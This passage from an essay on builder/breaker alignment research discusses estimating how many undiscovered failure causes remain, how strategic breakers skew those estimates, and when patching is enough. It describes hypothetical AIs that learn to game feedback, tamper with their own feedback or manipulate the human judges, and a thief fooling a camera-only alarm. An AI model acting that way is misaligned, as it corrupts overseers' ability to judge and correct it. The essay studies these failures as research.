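Six unseen causes may still be unlikely to turn up. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) estimate the chance that a user will meet a fault that testing missed by dividing the number of faults reported exactly once by the total number of reports. The same calculation for the 40 counterexamples gives 6/40, or 15%. They call this estimate an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate was at least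 as high as the true probability in just 53% of samples.

Both estimates assume that observations are independent random draws from the same population, but a breaker chooses what to submit. In the vault, no cause appears exactly once, so both formulas give zero. But the thief may also be the guard who answers the alarm, which is an obvious third cause. The breaker never looked there because a variant of the last counterexample was always easy to find.

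A breaker that earns points only for new causes pushes the estimate up instead. If it submits nine causes once each, the bias-corrected formula gives an estimate of 36 unseen causes. A breaker that benefits from ending the game early could reduce the estimate to zero by submitting every cause twice.

Even without an opponent, a search that adapts to what it finds causes errors in these estimates. *STADS* (2018) tested such estimates on AFL, a fuzzer that builds new inputs from its earlier discoveries. The bias was substantial just before and during sudden bursts of discovery, when an estimate would be most useful, but it shrank as discoveries slowed.

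Repairs also change which faults users can report. If the program crashes for every user at the sign-in screen, nobody can report the faults behind it until the crash is fixed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas claim validity only for the program in its current state, so a developer has to start again after a repair. The log must also include duplicates, because if each cause is listed only once, the estimated chance of finding a new one is 100%.

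These estimates would be more reliable if people who gain nothing from the result supplied the cases. For example, fifty people could each independently describe one way to rob the vault. The estimates would still reflect only the methods such people tend to think of, and a professional thief might think of another.

### Ways out of a stall

The easiest response to a stall is to ask the breaker for a recipe that generates the counterexamples, like Zagzebski's for definitions of knowledge. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives one for alignment. For any proposal to teach an AI through feedback, the breaker describes an AI, such as the human simulator, that has learned to model the feedback process and do whatever earns good feedback. Demski also describes a repair from Everitt and colleagues, in which people give feedback on hypothetical situations, including some where the AI tampers with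 its own feedback. The recipe still works after a small change, because the AI might manipulate the people who judge those situations. A builder who knows the recipe can use it to test a repair before submitting it.

Sometimes a recipe leads to an impossibility proof. Suppose the vault's alarm relies only on camera pictures, and a thief who takes the diamond can reproduce those pictures exactly. The alarm then responds the same way whether or not the diamond is there, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. This argument applies to every way of analysing the pictures, including those nobody has proposed. The builder can either add another source of information or argue that perfect copies are too difficult to make. For most of the repairs in the log, the builder chose the second option without specifying how difficult a copy had to be.

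Changing the terms of the proposal can help even without a proof, as it did when mathematicians stopped excluding solids with tunnels and began predicting their totals. Another way to do this is to restrict the language of repairs. Demski also describes research that begins when players notice the same words, such as "agent" or "optimization", recurring across rounds and pause to define them.

The builder and breaker can also swap roles. A breaker who has to write the repair soon learns which questions the counterexamples didn't answer, and a builder who has to attack it may recognise their own mistakes. Two copies of one model probably gain less from swapping.

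A new breaker who hasn't read the log may do better. In the cxxfilt experiments, every run found the same three common bugs, but no run found all nine. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* suggests that fuzzers might benefit from occasionally discarding some of their progress and starting again. But when Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although each figure comes from a single run. A reasonable compromise would be to let newcomers search first and read the log afterwards.

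Paying for causes gives both players a reason to do these things, if the judge can tell a cause from a variant.

### When patching is enough

Slow elimination, which Demski counts as progress, can save time. Suppose a patch takes a day and finding the root cause takes a month. Patching is then quicker if there are fewer than about thirty variants and the patches don't interfere with each other, though the builder would need some reason to believe there are so few.

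How often each failure occurs also matters. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten faults in an obscure settings menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. A developer whose users find faults by accident can reasonably fix the common ones and leave the rest. This approach doesn't work against a thief, who looks for the remaining faults, or under the worst-case standard.

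Patches can also give a builder time to find a better solution. Niels Bohr built his model of the atom on assumptions that contradicted each other, and Lakatos thought it was rational to set the contradiction aside temporarily and keep working. A builder can do the same by labelling a fix as a patch and writing down the problems it doesn't solve. The third camera in the vault would then be a stopgap that makes theft harder until somebody designs an alarm that doesn't depend on pictures.
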